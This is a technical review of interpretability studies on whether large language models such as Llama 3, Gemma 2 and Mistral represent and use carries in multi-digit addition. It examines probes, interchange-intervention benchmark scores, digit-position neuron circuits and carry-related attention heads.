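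The carries become readable in the same few layers as the totals, so they do not clearly come before the results that depend on them. A model that followed the column rules would need the carry from the units before it could compute the tens digit. Yan found the same general order in three other models of similar size, at somewhat different layers, but chose Llama for the main study because its probe signals were the clearest of the models screened.

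### What the probe can work out for itself

Even if a linear probe predicted the units carry perfectly, that would be weak evidence that the network computes it. If the hidden state encodes the size of each units digit separately, the probe can compute the carry itself by giving both digits a weight of 1 and setting its threshold at 9.5.

| Sum | Total of the units digits | Last digit of the answer | Carry from the units |
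|---|---|---|---|
| 142 + 235 = 377 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 144 + 235 = 379 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 145 + 235 = 380 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 147 + 235 = 382 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 141 + 231 = 372 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The threshold of 9.5 gives the right carry in all five rows and would do so for any other sum, because a carry occurs, by definition, when the sum is 10 or more.

The table also contains a cruder shortcut. In the first four rows, the units column carries exactly when the answer ends in a digit below 5. The last row breaks this rule, but on a set balanced like Yan's, the rule would be right about 75% of the time. Of the ten digit pairs that give a final 0, nine produce a carry, while none of the pairs that give a final 9 do. The last digit is available to the probe, since Yan's digit probes read all three answer digits from the same token.

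The sum of two three-digit numbers begins with 1 exactly when the hundreds column carries, because the sum is between 200 and 999 without that carry and between 1,000 and 1,998 with it. A probe for the hundreds carry therefore needs only to detect whether the model is about to write a token that starts with 1.

A probe for the tens carry could be right about 95.5% of the time on random sums without any information about the units column, by predicting a carry only when the tens digits sum to ten or more. Peak accuracies of around 95% therefore don't show that the hidden state encodes a carry passing from the units through the tens.

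The layers at which carries appear don't show whether the network computes them either. *All for One* (2025) reports that in mental arithmetic the last token receives information from the other tokens in a few middle layers, and that the meaningful computation then happens at the last token. In Llama 3 8B, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) identified attention heads that each copy one input token to the last position, including one in layer 15. Yan's carry probes start to improve at about the same depth, which may be because the network has begun to compute carries or only because the digits have arrived.

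If the hidden state held each units digit only as a position on one of Levy and Geva's circles, a linear probe that treated both digits alike would get only about 80 of the 100 digit pairs right. It would fail on pairs such as 9 + 2 because 9 lies next to 0 on the circle, even though 9 produces carries most easily and 0 never does. Accuracy near 100% therefore requires more information, which could be a carry or just a record of each digit's size.

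### Controls for a carry probe

Yan balanced the carry sets, tested the probes on sums they had not seen, and compared the scores with chance. Yan does not report four other controls that would have helped for the carry probes. Each would rule out a particular shortcut, but all four together would not prove that the network has a carry variable.

**Matched answer digits.** The probe would have to separate sums with the same last digit, and ideally the same hundreds digit, such as 147 + 235 = 382 and 141 + 231 = 372. It could then no longer use the last digit of the answer as a shortcut, but it could still use the units digits of the inputs, which add to 12 and 2. Wen and colleagues mapped the last layer's states in Qwen3-4B in two dimensions and found that states for the same output digit formed separate groups according to the incoming carry. These groups could reflect either the carry or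 the last digit of the column's own sum, because once the output digit is fixed, the carry determines that last digit. If the output is 3, a carry of 0 means that the column's digits add to a number ending in 3, and a carry of 1 means that they add to a number ending in 2.

The tens digits add to nine in both 147 + 252 and 147 + 253, but only the second sum carries out of the tens. A probe that tells such sums apart must use information from the units column. It could still do the addition itself, by giving the tens digits ten times the weight of the units digits and checking whether the total reaches 100. The totals here are 99 and 100, so an error of a tenth in one stored tens digit could change the result. Success on columns that add to nine would therefore be harder to attribute to separately stored digits.

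Yan's test sums were new, but they reused pairs of units digits from the training sums. With 800 training sums, each of the 100 possible pairs appears about eight times, so a probe could learn pair by pair which ones carry. Testing the probe on pairs left out of training, such as 7 + 5, would rule this out. It wouldn't rule out a probe that adds the digits itself, since that probe can learn its weights from other pairs, such as 7 + 4 and 8 + 5.

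*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks with random labels for probes of words. A linear probe that identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy also reached 71.2% on the random labels. For carries, a researcher would give each pair of units digits a random label of 0 or 1. A much lower score on these labels than on the real carry would show that the probe was not just memorising pairs. However, a probe that adds two separately stored digits would also pass this test easily, because a threshold on their sum gives the carry but usually can't reproduce an arbitrary labelling of the pairs.

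*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) provides a more direct check on whether the probe does the arithmetic. For three-digit sums in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, probes with one hidden layer could already read the input digits at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes recovered the hundreds digit of the correct answer well only in much deeper layers. If the probes had been adding the inputs themselves, they should have succeeded as soon as the digits were available. The same comparison for Llama would require a layer where the last token holds the units digits but a probe cannot yet read the carry, and Yan did not probe for the input digits.

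### Readable but not used

Even if a probe passed every one of these checks and the network had computed the carry, the network might not use it to write its answer. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence models can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties from a model's representations and measured the effect on its behaviour. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the task depended on it. Yan acknowledges this limit and leaves interventions to future work, and Dalton notes the same limit for carry probes on Olmo 3.

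In an example from addition, Sun and colleagues chose 800 sums so that the model got the hundreds digit right on half of them and wrong on the other half. Simple probes recovered the correct digit from the hidden states of the deeper layers more than 90% of the time. Even if the probes were right on every sum the model had solved, they must also have been right on about 80% of those it had failed. Sun and colleagues suspect that the probes sharpen partial, noisy information about the result that the model's output step doesn't fully use.

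## Swapping the carry in two-digit addition: the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Swapping a carry between two sums tests whether a model uses the carry, which a probe cannot do. Mueller and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B in April 2025, as part of their MIB benchmark. In one of its two tracks, they name a causal variable in advance, such as the carry in two-digit addition, and score each method on how well it locates that variable in a model's hidden states.

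### The causal model and the search

The causal model is the one described earlier, with a variable for each of the four input digits and one for the carry. The leading part of the answer is the sum of the tens digits and the carry. For 57 + 66 = 123, it is 5 + 6 + 1 = 12. Since the leading part can be larger than nine, the causal model doesn't need a second carry.

The sums combine numbers of one or two digits in six wordings, such as "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" and "27 + 64 =". Without seeing any examples, Llama solved 96% of the test sums and Gemma solved 65%. Mueller and colleagues discarded every pair in which the model got either sum wrong, because otherwise a wrong answer after a swap could be an ordinary mistake. This removes few of Llama's pairs, but it would leave only about 42% of Gemma's (0.65²) if errors on the two sums were independent. The Gemma results therefore apply only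 to sums that the model answers correctly.

Mueller and colleagues searched for the carry at two tokens: the last token of the second number, where the model has first read both numbers, and the last token of the prompt, where it starts to write the answer. In every layer, they tried each method at both tokens and kept the better result. DAS, which learns the directions to swap, used 16 directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional hidden state and trained on about 30,000 pairs. A swap counted as a success only if Llama's complete answer matched the causal model's prediction.

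### Scores for five methods

The simplest of the five methods copies the whole hidden state from source to base. Three others learn a mask that selects which members of a predefined set to copy. Depending on the method, the set consists of the individual dimensions of the hidden state, its principal components (the directions in which it varies most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct hidden states from a few active features in a large dictionary. The fifth, DAS, learns new directions for the variable being tested.

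The table gives the interchange accuracy of each method on the carry, averaged over all layers and in the best layer.

| Method | Llama, mean | Llama, best layer | Gemma, mean | Gemma, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 54% | 65% | 31% | 35% |
| Mask over dimensions | 47% | 58% | 33% | 43% |
| Mask over principal components | 37% | 56% | 32% | 44% |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 38% | 55% | 32% | 44% |
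| Whole hidden state | 35% | 45% | 29% | 35% |

Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as chance level and see only faint signs of success in Llama. The mean across layers is low partly because it includes layers where nobody would expect a carry, such as those before the model has combined the two numbers. The best layer is therefore the fairer measure of whether a carry exists anywhere in the model.

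DAS did much better on multiple-choice questions with four lettered options, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" The causal model for these questions first determines the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. In the best layer, DAS reached 91% for the position in Llama and 93% in Gemma, also with 16 directions. For the letter, it reached 100% and 97% using half the dimensions of the hidden state. DAS had only about 300 training pairs for these questions, a hundredth of what it had for the carry, so a lack of training data is unlikely to explain the poor results on addition.

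### Pairs that a copied answer can pass

Half of the test pairs for the carry are random. In the other half, according to Mueller and colleagues' appendix, the source always introduces a carry that the base lacks or removes one it has. Their main text says these pairs "do not change" the carry, but this appears to be a slip, since their example does change it.

In the example, the base is 17 + 75 = 92 and the source is 11 + 71 = 82. The base has a carry because 7 + 5 = 12, and the source has none because 1 + 1 = 2. Replacing the base's carry with the source's changes the leading part of the base's answer to 1 + 7 + 0 = 8 and leaves the last digit as 2, so the causal model predicts 82, which is also the source's answer.

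This happens with every pair of this design. The source has the same tens digits as the base, and its answer has the same last digit, so the two answers differ only because of the carry. Mueller and colleagues kept the rest fixed to make a swap less likely to disturb anything other than the carry. But this also lets a swap pass by copying the source's finished answer.

Random pairs reveal that error. In one example from the benchmark, the base is 27 + 64 = 91 and the source is 42 + 29 = 71. Both sums carry, so swapping the carry should leave the answer at 91. The next table shows what the model would answer depending on what the swap copies.

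| What the swap copies | 11 + 71 into 17 + 75 | 42 + 29 into 27 + 64 |
|---|---|---|
| The carry (the correct result) | 82 | 91 |
| Nothing the model uses | 92 | 91 |
| Both units digits of the question | 82 | 91 |
| The leading digit of the answer | 82 | 71 |
| The whole answer | 82 | 71 |

Neither pair is enough on its own. A swap that has no effect passes the second pair, and a swap that copies the answer passes the first. A swap that copies the units digits of the question passes both, but only because the answers to 42 + 29 and 27 + 64 both happen to end in 1. It would fail on most random pairs, as it did earlier on 17 + 25 and 30 + 47.

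In the appendix, Mueller and colleagues report Llama's results separately for the two kinds of pairs. On the pairs built around the carry, DAS and copying the whole hidden state both appear to find the carry at the last token, in the middle layers. But Mueller and colleagues think both methods are probably finding the tens digit of the answer, which on these pairs changes exactly when the carry does. On random pairs, they report "a total failure".

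### What a score of 65% is worth

The benchmark's score is the average over the two kinds of pairs, so it needs its own baseline. As before, a swap that does nothing passes about half of the random pairs. But it fails every pair built around the carry, since those always require the answer to change, so the baseline score is about 25%.

Muratore and Mathis (2026) later measured this floor in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. They swapped 16 random directions instead of learned ones and got 26% in both models, both in the best layer and on average, so random directions evidently have almost no effect on the answer.

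The same reasoning gives the expected score for other kinds of swap. The figures below assume that all numbers from 0 to 99 are equally likely and that the model otherwise adds correctly.

| What the swap does | Pairs built around the carry | Random pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Copies the whole answer | 100% | 1% | 50% |
| Copies all but the last digit of the answer | 100% | 7% | 53% |
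| Copies both units digits of the question | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| Moves the answer by ten toward the source's answer | 100% | 27% | 64% |
| Copies the carry | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The swap in the fifth row moves the base's answer by ten toward the source's. This is always correct on the pairs built around the carry, because their two answers always differ by ten. On random pairs, the carry differs about half the time, and when it does, the shift goes in the right direction slightly more often than not. This swap is contrived, and nothing indicates that DAS found it, but it shows that a score of 64% is possible without transferring a carry.

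The best score for copying Llama's whole hidden state is 45%, close to the 50% for copying the answer. The gap may be due to the roughly 10% of bases whose units digits add to nine. These bases have no carry, so their sources would need units digits that add to 19, which is impossible. If the benchmark gives them some other source with a carry, copying the answer would fail on them and the expected score would fall to about 45%.

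DAS's best score on Llama, 65%, is higher than any copying of digits or answers would give. To reach that average, DAS must have passed at least 30% of the random pairs, even if it passed every pair built around the carry. Making no swap would pass 50% of the random pairs. The "total failure" on random pairs is therefore consistent with a success rate between 30% and 50%, but not with every swap failing. At such a rate, the learned swap does worse on random pairs than making no swap, whereas a real carry variable would pass nearly all of them.

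In Gemma, no method scored more than 44%, which is above the floor but below what copying the answer would achieve in a model that writes it as one token. The test is also harder to interpret in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the models differ because Llama treats each of these numbers as a single token, while Gemma splits them into digits. About half of the sums have three-digit answers, which begin with 1. In 57 + 66 = 123, for example, removing the carry gives 113, so Gemma's first digit is the same either way. The carry affects only the next digit, so Gemma may not need it at the last token of the prompt. Gemma could still hold a carry at the last token of the second number, but the methods found no clear sign of one there either.

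### Later attempts on the same task

Mueller and colleagues left the benchmark open to new methods and expected that beating their scores would take real progress. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the first organised attempt, in which one team entered the track with two extensions of DAS. The orthogonal featuriser passes the features through a tanh function, which flattens large values. The non-linear featuriser adds a small neural network that mixes the features during training.

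The orthogonal featuriser clearly outperformed DAS on another benchmark task, which involves naming a city's country, continent or language. For the country in Llama, it raised the best-layer score from 64% to 79%. On the carry, its mean score was 53% and its best-layer score was 65%, practically the same as with DAS. This difference between the tasks makes it less likely that DAS simply trained badly on addition. The team submitted no carry score for the non-linear featuriser.

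Muratore and Mathis changed the training target instead. DAS learns from answers that the causal model has computed for each pair. In their method, the researcher only lists the two possible answers to each sum, with and without a carry from the units. For 47 + 28 these are 75 and 65. The language model's probabilities for the two answers then give the relative probability of a carry. Training looks for 16 directions along which replacing the base's activations with the source's also gives the base the source's relative probability of a carry. As Muratore and Mathis acknowledge, the researcher still needs to know how a carry changes a sum to list the two answers.

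Their best-layer scores were 64% on Llama and 46% on Gemma, with means of 52% and 38%. The Llama scores are slightly below those of DAS. The Gemma scores are the highest on the task so far, but below the 50% possible from copying an answer in a model with one-token answers.

They also found that the conference version of the benchmark paper and its latest preprint report different carry scores, though the other columns match. They quote the preprint's scores, which they could reproduce from the released code. The first table above uses the same scores.

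Muratore and Mathis also score Gemma with a more favourable measure. The benchmark lets the model write freely, and after a swap Gemma often wrote a number that was neither of the two listed answers. When they checked only which of the two answers the model ranked higher, the score in layer 19 rose from 46.3% to 71.3%. They conclude that the carry does move, and that the model then makes errors while writing out the digits.

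The higher score is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the looser rule also makes it easier to pass by copying the source's answer. Copying still passes every pair built around the carry. On a random pair, the copied answer is usually neither of the two options. If 71 replaces 91 in the example above, the model has to choose between 91 and 81, and the copied 71 does little to favor the right one. If that choice is close to chance, copying would score about 75% under this rule. The 71.3% could therefore come from a swapped carry, but it could also come from copying.

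### Asking for a carry without a source

Muratore and Mathis also tried to set the carry directly. In layer 21 of Gemma, they trained the 16 directions together with a controller, a small linear function that takes a requested preference and calculates how far to push the hidden state along those directions. For 47 + 28, the requested preference might be for 65, the answer without a carry. They limited the push to roughly the size an ordinary swap can produce.

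Gemma gave the requested answer 63.7% of the time. Copying the directions from a real sum with the requested carry worked 50.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. In a variant that also trained the model to keep its probability on the two listed answers, Gemma gave the requested answer 75.0% of the time.

Muratore and Mathis can push Gemma's answer up or down by ten with some reliability, but copying the same kind of state from another sum doesn't transfer that sum's carry. If the directions held the carry that Gemma computes, the copy should have worked too. A simpler possibility is that the controller learned to add ten to an answer or subtract ten from it, which would produce the requested changes without showing how Gemma gets from the units digits to the tens digit.

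Such a push could even pass a swap test through the kind of false link between unrelated directions that Sutter and colleagues describe in *Parasite Features*. They mention directions that add a constant to the results of arithmetic. A linear map could connect one that shifts the answer by ten to an unrelated direction that only separates sums with a units carry from those without.

Sutter and colleagues report that DAS found such links in two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than the rotations it normally learns. Even a score near 100% on both kinds of pairs would therefore not prove a carry without further checks. The benchmark's low scores are less ambiguous in this respect, since a spurious carry would have raised them.

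### No carry, or a carry that linear swaps miss

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the results are poor because the models may have no carry variable, or may store one in a non-linear form that the five methods cannot isolate. They give the example of "onion" representations in small recurrent networks, which Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained to repeat sequences of symbols. Those networks distinguish positions in a sequence mainly by the size of the stored values, not their direction, so no fixed set of directions isolates a single position.

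*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable non-linearly. The best-known curved shapes in language models, such as the circles on which Levy and Geva found digits, are not counterexamples, because a circle lies in a flat plane and DAS can swap a plane with just two of its 16 directions.

Another reason to doubt the non-linear explanation is that Yan's linear probes read the carries accurately in Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model the benchmark used. If the two models' hidden states are similar, a linear probe can find the carry, so a non-linear code isn't needed to explain why it is hard to find. But swapping the carry still fails to change the answer. This could mean that Llama doesn't use what the probe reads, or that the probe works out the carry from the separate digits. Llama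 could still have a second, non-linear record of the carry and use that one, but the benchmark's results give no specific reason to think so.

Mueller and colleagues encourage searching with non-linear maps, but this may not settle the matter, because such maps can succeed too easily. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues trained maps made of several layers of a reversible neural network, which can transform a hidden state non-linearly and then restore it exactly. On a task that compares two pairs of inputs, these maps reached more than 80% interchange accuracy in a network with random weights.

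They did the same with language models that had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The maps matched an algorithm for this task even to models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task. In a larger model that did learn it, a flexible enough map reached nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, while linear maps came close only once the model could do the task.

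A high score from a non-linear map would be weak evidence that Llama has a carry variable. The hidden state almost certainly contains enough information to recover both numbers, so a flexible enough map could add the units digits itself and then shift the state to whatever produces the required answer. Arad and colleagues raise this concern about the non-linear featuriser and call for further checks that the model uses the features the featuriser finds.

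This objection is limited, however, because the theorem behind it establishes only that a suitable map exists, not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low. For one algorithm in the comparison task, accuracy stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps, apparently because the maps were not flexible enough. Sutter and colleagues don't rule out non-linear searches, but they advise researchers to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

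Two controls would make a non-linear search for the carry more informative. The first is to hold out some pairs of units digits for the test, as with the probes, so that a flexible map can't pass by memorising which pairs produce a carry. The second is to run the same search on a model that cannot add, such as GPT-2 Small. It solved almost none of the benchmark's sums, so the search would have to skip the filter for correct answers. If the search also found a carry in GPT-2 Small, finding one in Llama would be no evidence that Llama uses it.

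## Changing one answer digit in Llama 3 8B and watching its neighbour

Another way to search for the carry is to change one digit of the answer inside the network and check whether the next digit changes too. If the new units digit comes from a column that adds to ten or more, the column rules require the tens digit to go up by one. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues made such replacements in Llama 3 8B in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025). They identified groups of MLP neurons that were each tied to a single column, which they call digit-position circuits. They then swapped the neurons' values between two sums and checked which digits of the answer changed. Levy and Geva had already found that the model represents numbers digit by digit, and the circuits were meant to show that it also adds them digit by digit.

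### Picking the neurons of one column

To find the circuits, Baeumel and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on 1,000 three-digit sums in which no column carries. Each prompt gave one solved example, 157 + 431 = 588, before the sum, and the model got every sum right. For each column, they grouped the sums by the pair of digits in it. For the units column, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 are in the same group because both have 7 + 1 there. A neuron that processes the units digits should have similar values on these two sums and different values on sums with other units digits.

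The Fisher score measures how far a neuron fits this description:

F = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c²

Here n_c is the number of sums with digit pair c, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on those sums, and μ is its mean over all sums. The top of the fraction is the variation between groups and the bottom is the variation within them. The digit pair therefore accounts for a share F / (1 + F) of the neuron's total variation, or half when F is 1. Without a carry, the units column can hold 55 digit pairs, so a neuron unrelated to the column would score about 0.06 by chance.

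Baeumel and colleagues tried seven thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0 and reported the best one for each circuit. For Llama 3 8B these were 0.6 for the units, 0.5 for the tens and 0.9 for the hundreds, which means the digit pair explains at least 38%, 33% and 47% of a neuron's variation, respectively.

The three circuits are large. On average, 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer belong to at least one of them, so the average circuit must take up at least a fifth of the layer. The circuits are mostly distinct, with an overlap below 2% at thresholds of 0.7 or more. Neurons within a circuit respond to different things. In the units circuit, for example, one neuron responds when the second number ends in 2, another when the answer ends in 6, and a third when the answer is even. The circuit therefore contains information about the question's digits as well as the answer digit.

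### Swapping one digit of the answer

The swap is an interchange intervention at the last token of the prompt. Attention heads bring the numbers to that token at about layers 15 and 16, so Baeumel and colleagues swapped circuit neurons from those layers up to layer 24. Extending the range to layer 28 made no significant difference.

The paper's example uses the base 347 + 231 = 578 and the source 261 + 512 = 773. When the units circuit takes its values from the source, the answer becomes 573, with the source's 3 in place of the base's 8. Llama 3 writes 573 as a single token, so the model combines digits from two sums within that token. However, this pair could not show a change in the tens digit, because both answers have a 7 there.

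The 200 test pairs avoid that problem. In each pair, the base and source share one addend, and their other addends differ in every digit, as in 123 + 456 = 579 and 123 + 562 = 685. No column carries, so the two answers also differ in every digit. Taking each digit from one answer or the other gives eight possible results, and a units swap should produce only 575.

The next table gives the results for pairs that differ in the second number. The middle columns show changes in average probability, in percentage points. The table also includes the share of probability that went to numbers outside the eight combinations, which can be calculated from the published figures. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the model's preferred answer changed from the original to the intended one.

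| Model | Digit swapped | Original answer | Intended answer | Outside the eight combinations | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Units | −79 | +31 | +30 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | Tens | −57 | +23 | +26 | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | Hundreds | −77 | +46 | +25 | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Units | −37 | +23 | +7 | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | Tens | −29 | +18 | +8 | 15% |
| Llama 3 70B | Hundreds | −41 | +30 | +9 | 33.5% |
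| Olmo 2 7B | Units | −86 | +28 | +35 | 44% |
| Olmo 2 7B | Tens | −83 | +43 | +29 | 54% |
| Olmo 2 7B | Hundreds | −78 | +37 | +34 | 51.5% |

In all nine rows, the intended answer gained more than any of the other six combinations. The three circuits are controls for one another, since a swap that only disturbed the network would not change a different digit for each circuit. Llama 3 8B gave similar results when the first number differed instead of the second, with flip rates of 42.5%, 38.5% and 58.5%.

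In the two smaller models, between a quarter and a third of all probability moved to numbers outside the eight combinations, so Baeumel and colleagues' conclusion that the other digits remain largely unaffected is too strong for these models. Those numbers either have at least one digit that comes from neither sum or don't have three digits. The units swap in Llama 3 8B also raised the probability of answers like 585, which contain both the source's tens digit and its units digit, by 10.6 points. The 70B model changed its answer less often, but between 62% and 72% of the probability that the original answer lost went to the intended one, compared with 39% to 59% in the 8B model.

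### When the new digit comes with a carry

No column carried in the tests so far, so the answer digits did not depend on one another. Baeumel and colleagues then ran two tests on Llama 3 8B, with 200 samples each, in which the swapped column carries in the source but not in the base.

For the units, the base is again 347 + 231 = 578, and the source is 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 = 12. If the units circuit delivers only the answer digit, the model should write 572. If it also delivers the carry, the tens digit should rise by one, giving 582.

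For the tens, the source is 347 + 482 = 829, where 4 + 8 = 12. The model should write 528 if only the tens digit changes and 628 if the hundreds digit also receives the carry. The possible outcomes are:

| What the swap delivers | Units circuit from 347 + 415 | Tens circuit from 347 + 482 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 578 | 578 |
| The answer digit | 572 | 528 |
| The carry | 588 | 678 |
| The answer digit and the carry | 582 | 628 |
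| The whole answer | 762 | 829 |

In both tests, the answer without the carry gained the most probability. Answers like 572 gained more than answers like 582, and answers like 528 gained more than answers like 628. Baeumel and colleagues plot the gains in two charts and describe the gain for carry-adjusted answers only as "significantly smaller". Because a smaller gain need not be zero, the swap may have passed on a carry in a minority of cases.

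The answer 572 is still informative. A model that followed the rules of addition and added 7 + 5 in the units column would write 2 and carry 1, so the tens digit could not stay at 7. The swap changed the units digit without changing the carry that belongs to it, so the tens digit does not get its carry mainly from the units circuit.

Baeumel and colleagues take this as further evidence that the circuits work largely independently. They suggest that "separate mechanisms" probably determine and process the carry. The data support the claim of independence more directly than the suggestion about the carry.

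### Where a carry could still be

The swap does not change the attention heads, the neurons outside the circuit, or anything at earlier tokens, so the heads still bring the base's own digits to the last token. After the units swap, the hidden state contains both the base's 7 and 1 and the output of neurons that processed 7 and 5. Any part of the network that computes the carry directly from the base's digits will get 7 + 1 = 8, with no carry, and the tens digit will stay at 7.

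Several quite different networks would therefore write 572:

- one in which neurons outside the units circuit compute the carry from the digits;
- one that computes the carry at the token of the second number, and whose attention heads then move it to the last token;
- one that has no carry, and takes the tens digit from an estimate of the whole sum that the units circuit does not affect.

The selection of neurons makes the first possibility harder to dismiss. Baeumel and colleagues chose the circuits using 1,000 sums without carries, so the selection data included none of the 45 pairs of units digits, out of 100, that produce a carry. A neuron whose activation depended only on whether the units column carries would not vary with the digit pair on these sums. Its Fisher score would be close to zero, and the method would leave it out. The carry test therefore used a set of neurons that excluded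 the most obvious candidates for a carry variable.

Attention heads are another candidate, and Baeumel and colleagues say that their analysis does not account for them. *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Peixu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) locates control of the carry in Mistral-7B in heads in the middle layers. Carries can also be read from the layers that the swap covered. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, Yan's probes could read them from the last token by layer 19, though the probes may have computed them from the digits.

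### The same test in Gemma

The result for the tens does not hold for every model. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues swapped tens neurons between the same two sums in Gemma-2-9B, and the hundreds digit tended to rise by one.

Tokenization is one likely reason for the difference. Gemma writes one digit at a time, so when it is about to write the hundreds digit, the tens column matters only for its carry. Baeumel and colleagues found that, at this step, Gemma's tens circuit is large only in layers 28 to 31 and there is no units circuit. They suggest that the tens circuit may determine whether a carry affects the next digit. Llama 3 produces all three digits at once, so its tens circuit has to supply the tens digit itself.

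The Gemma result also limits the objection about selection, because neurons chosen on sums without carries can pass on a carry, perhaps in the form of the column's total. Llama 3 8B could have worked the same way, but its hundreds digit usually did not change. If the model uses a carry, the hundreds digit apparently gets it from somewhere other than the output of the tens circuit.

### Success or failure

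In a review of earlier work, Dalton describes the Llama experiment as a failure, writing that patching these circuits "failed to appropriately adjust carries", and compares the result with similar difficulties in Olmo 3. In Dalton's view, no study of pretrained models had found a representation that changes an answer digit correctly, updates the resulting carry and preserves the rest of the computation. Dalton therefore questions whether the circuits are faithful to what the model does or are only an incidental part of it.

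Baeumel and colleagues take the unchanged neighbour as confirmation that each circuit handles one column. Dalton accepts the same result but argues that a circuit that really did the addition in a column would also have to produce that column's carry. Column addition supports Dalton, because a total of 12 gives both the digit 2 and the carry 1, so a circuit that supplies the 2 without affecting the next column does at most half of the addition.

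The swaps changed the intended digit in up to 68.5% of pairs, so the model does use these neurons to write its answer, and "incidental" is too strong. Baeumel and colleagues inferred their "separate mechanisms" from what the circuits did not do. Llama 3 8B adds three-digit numbers with carries almost perfectly, so something in it must make the tens digit depend on the units column. That could be a carry variable, but the experiment did not change it, so we cannot tell from these results.

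A further swap would test whether the tens circuit's output already includes the carry. In 347 + 415 = 762, the tens digits add to 5, and the carry from the units makes the answer digit 6. A researcher could copy the tens circuit's output from this sum into 347 + 231 = 578, which has no carry from the units. An answer of 568 would mean that the output already includes the carry, while 558 would mean that the network adds the carry later or by another route.

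The other swap would reverse the original test. The source 347 + 235 = 582 differs from the base only in its last digit and the carry this digit causes. A researcher could copy everything at the last token from this source except the units circuit, which would keep its base values. If the model then wrote 588, the units digit would have stayed while the carry moved, and the researcher could continue the search in the copied part of the state, though that part might contain only the two units digits rather than a carry.

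## Attention heads that affect carrying in Mistral 7B

Only attention heads move information between tokens in a transformer, so a model needs them to compute any carry that depends on digits at other tokens. Peixu and colleagues studied the heads of Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma-7B, three models that write one digit per token.

An attention head computes a *value vector* from the hidden state at each token it can attend to. It also gives each of these tokens an *attention weight*, and its output is the weighted sum of the value vectors. An experimenter can therefore change either the weights or the value vectors, and Peixu and colleagues did both.

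### Finding the heads

They sorted sums by the length of the carry that reaches the digit being written. A carry of length 1 comes from the next column to the right, like the one into the hundreds in 147 + 293 = 440. A carry of length 2 passes through one column that adds to nine, as in 445 + 357 = 802. For each length, they paired sums that have such a carry with sums that don't, and then went through the heads one at a time:

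1. Run the model on one sum and record the head's value vector at a digit token.
2. Run it on the other sum with that vector in place of the original.
3. Measure how much the output probability changes, which they call the total effect.

| Model | Carry length | Heads with the largest effect (layer:head) | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 20:30 and 17:25 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 15:20 and 3:17 | 0.02 |
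| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 15:15 and 13:23 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 14:4 and 14:7 | 0.04 |

In Gemma-7B, the important heads are in layers 20 to 23. Peixu and colleagues conclude that a few heads in the middle layers control the carry and that different heads handle different lengths. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second. Mistral has 1,024 heads, so some pair would rank first even if no head mattered much. The same pairs ranked first again after Peixu and colleagues added digits that never carry on both sides of each number, turning 445 + 357 into 2144552 + 3235715, so the small effects are probably not just noise. But an effect of 0.02 is too small to show that a head controls carries of length 2.

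*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) independently supports the heads for length 1, having already found them in two related models by a different method. Kruthoff ran 1,000 four-digit sums and looked for heads with a "staircase" pattern, in which successive tokens attend to successive digits, then removed pairs of the heads that showed it most often. In Zephyr 7B, a chat model made from Mistral-7B, the two most important pairs were 17:25 with 17:26 and 20:30 with 20:31. In Llemma 7B, a mathematics model built from Code Llama, which descends from Llama 2 (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Llemma*), the most important pair was 13:23 with 15:15. Peixu and colleagues found the same two heads in Llama 2, and the match is unlikely to be chance.

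Removing either pair of heads cut Zephyr's accuracy from 85% to about 35%, and removing Llemma's pair cut its accuracy from 87% to 30%. None of the three lower columns carries in 17% of the sums (0.55³), so Llemma could have solved at most that share if it had lost every carry. Some carries must therefore have reached the answer without these two heads.

### Digits of the next column

In the pretrained models, the heads for length 1 always attend to the digits just to the right of the column being computed. When Mistral is about to write the hundreds digit of 147 + 253, these heads attend to the 4 and the 5 in the tens column. This is consistent with the one-column lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues inferred from errors.

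A hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones. The 5 in 253 comes before the 3, so the hidden state at the 5 cannot reflect the 3. A head that attends only to the two tens digits therefore gets the same input from those digits in 147 + 252 = 399 and 147 + 253 = 400. If the model writes the right first digit in both cases, the difference must come from somewhere else.

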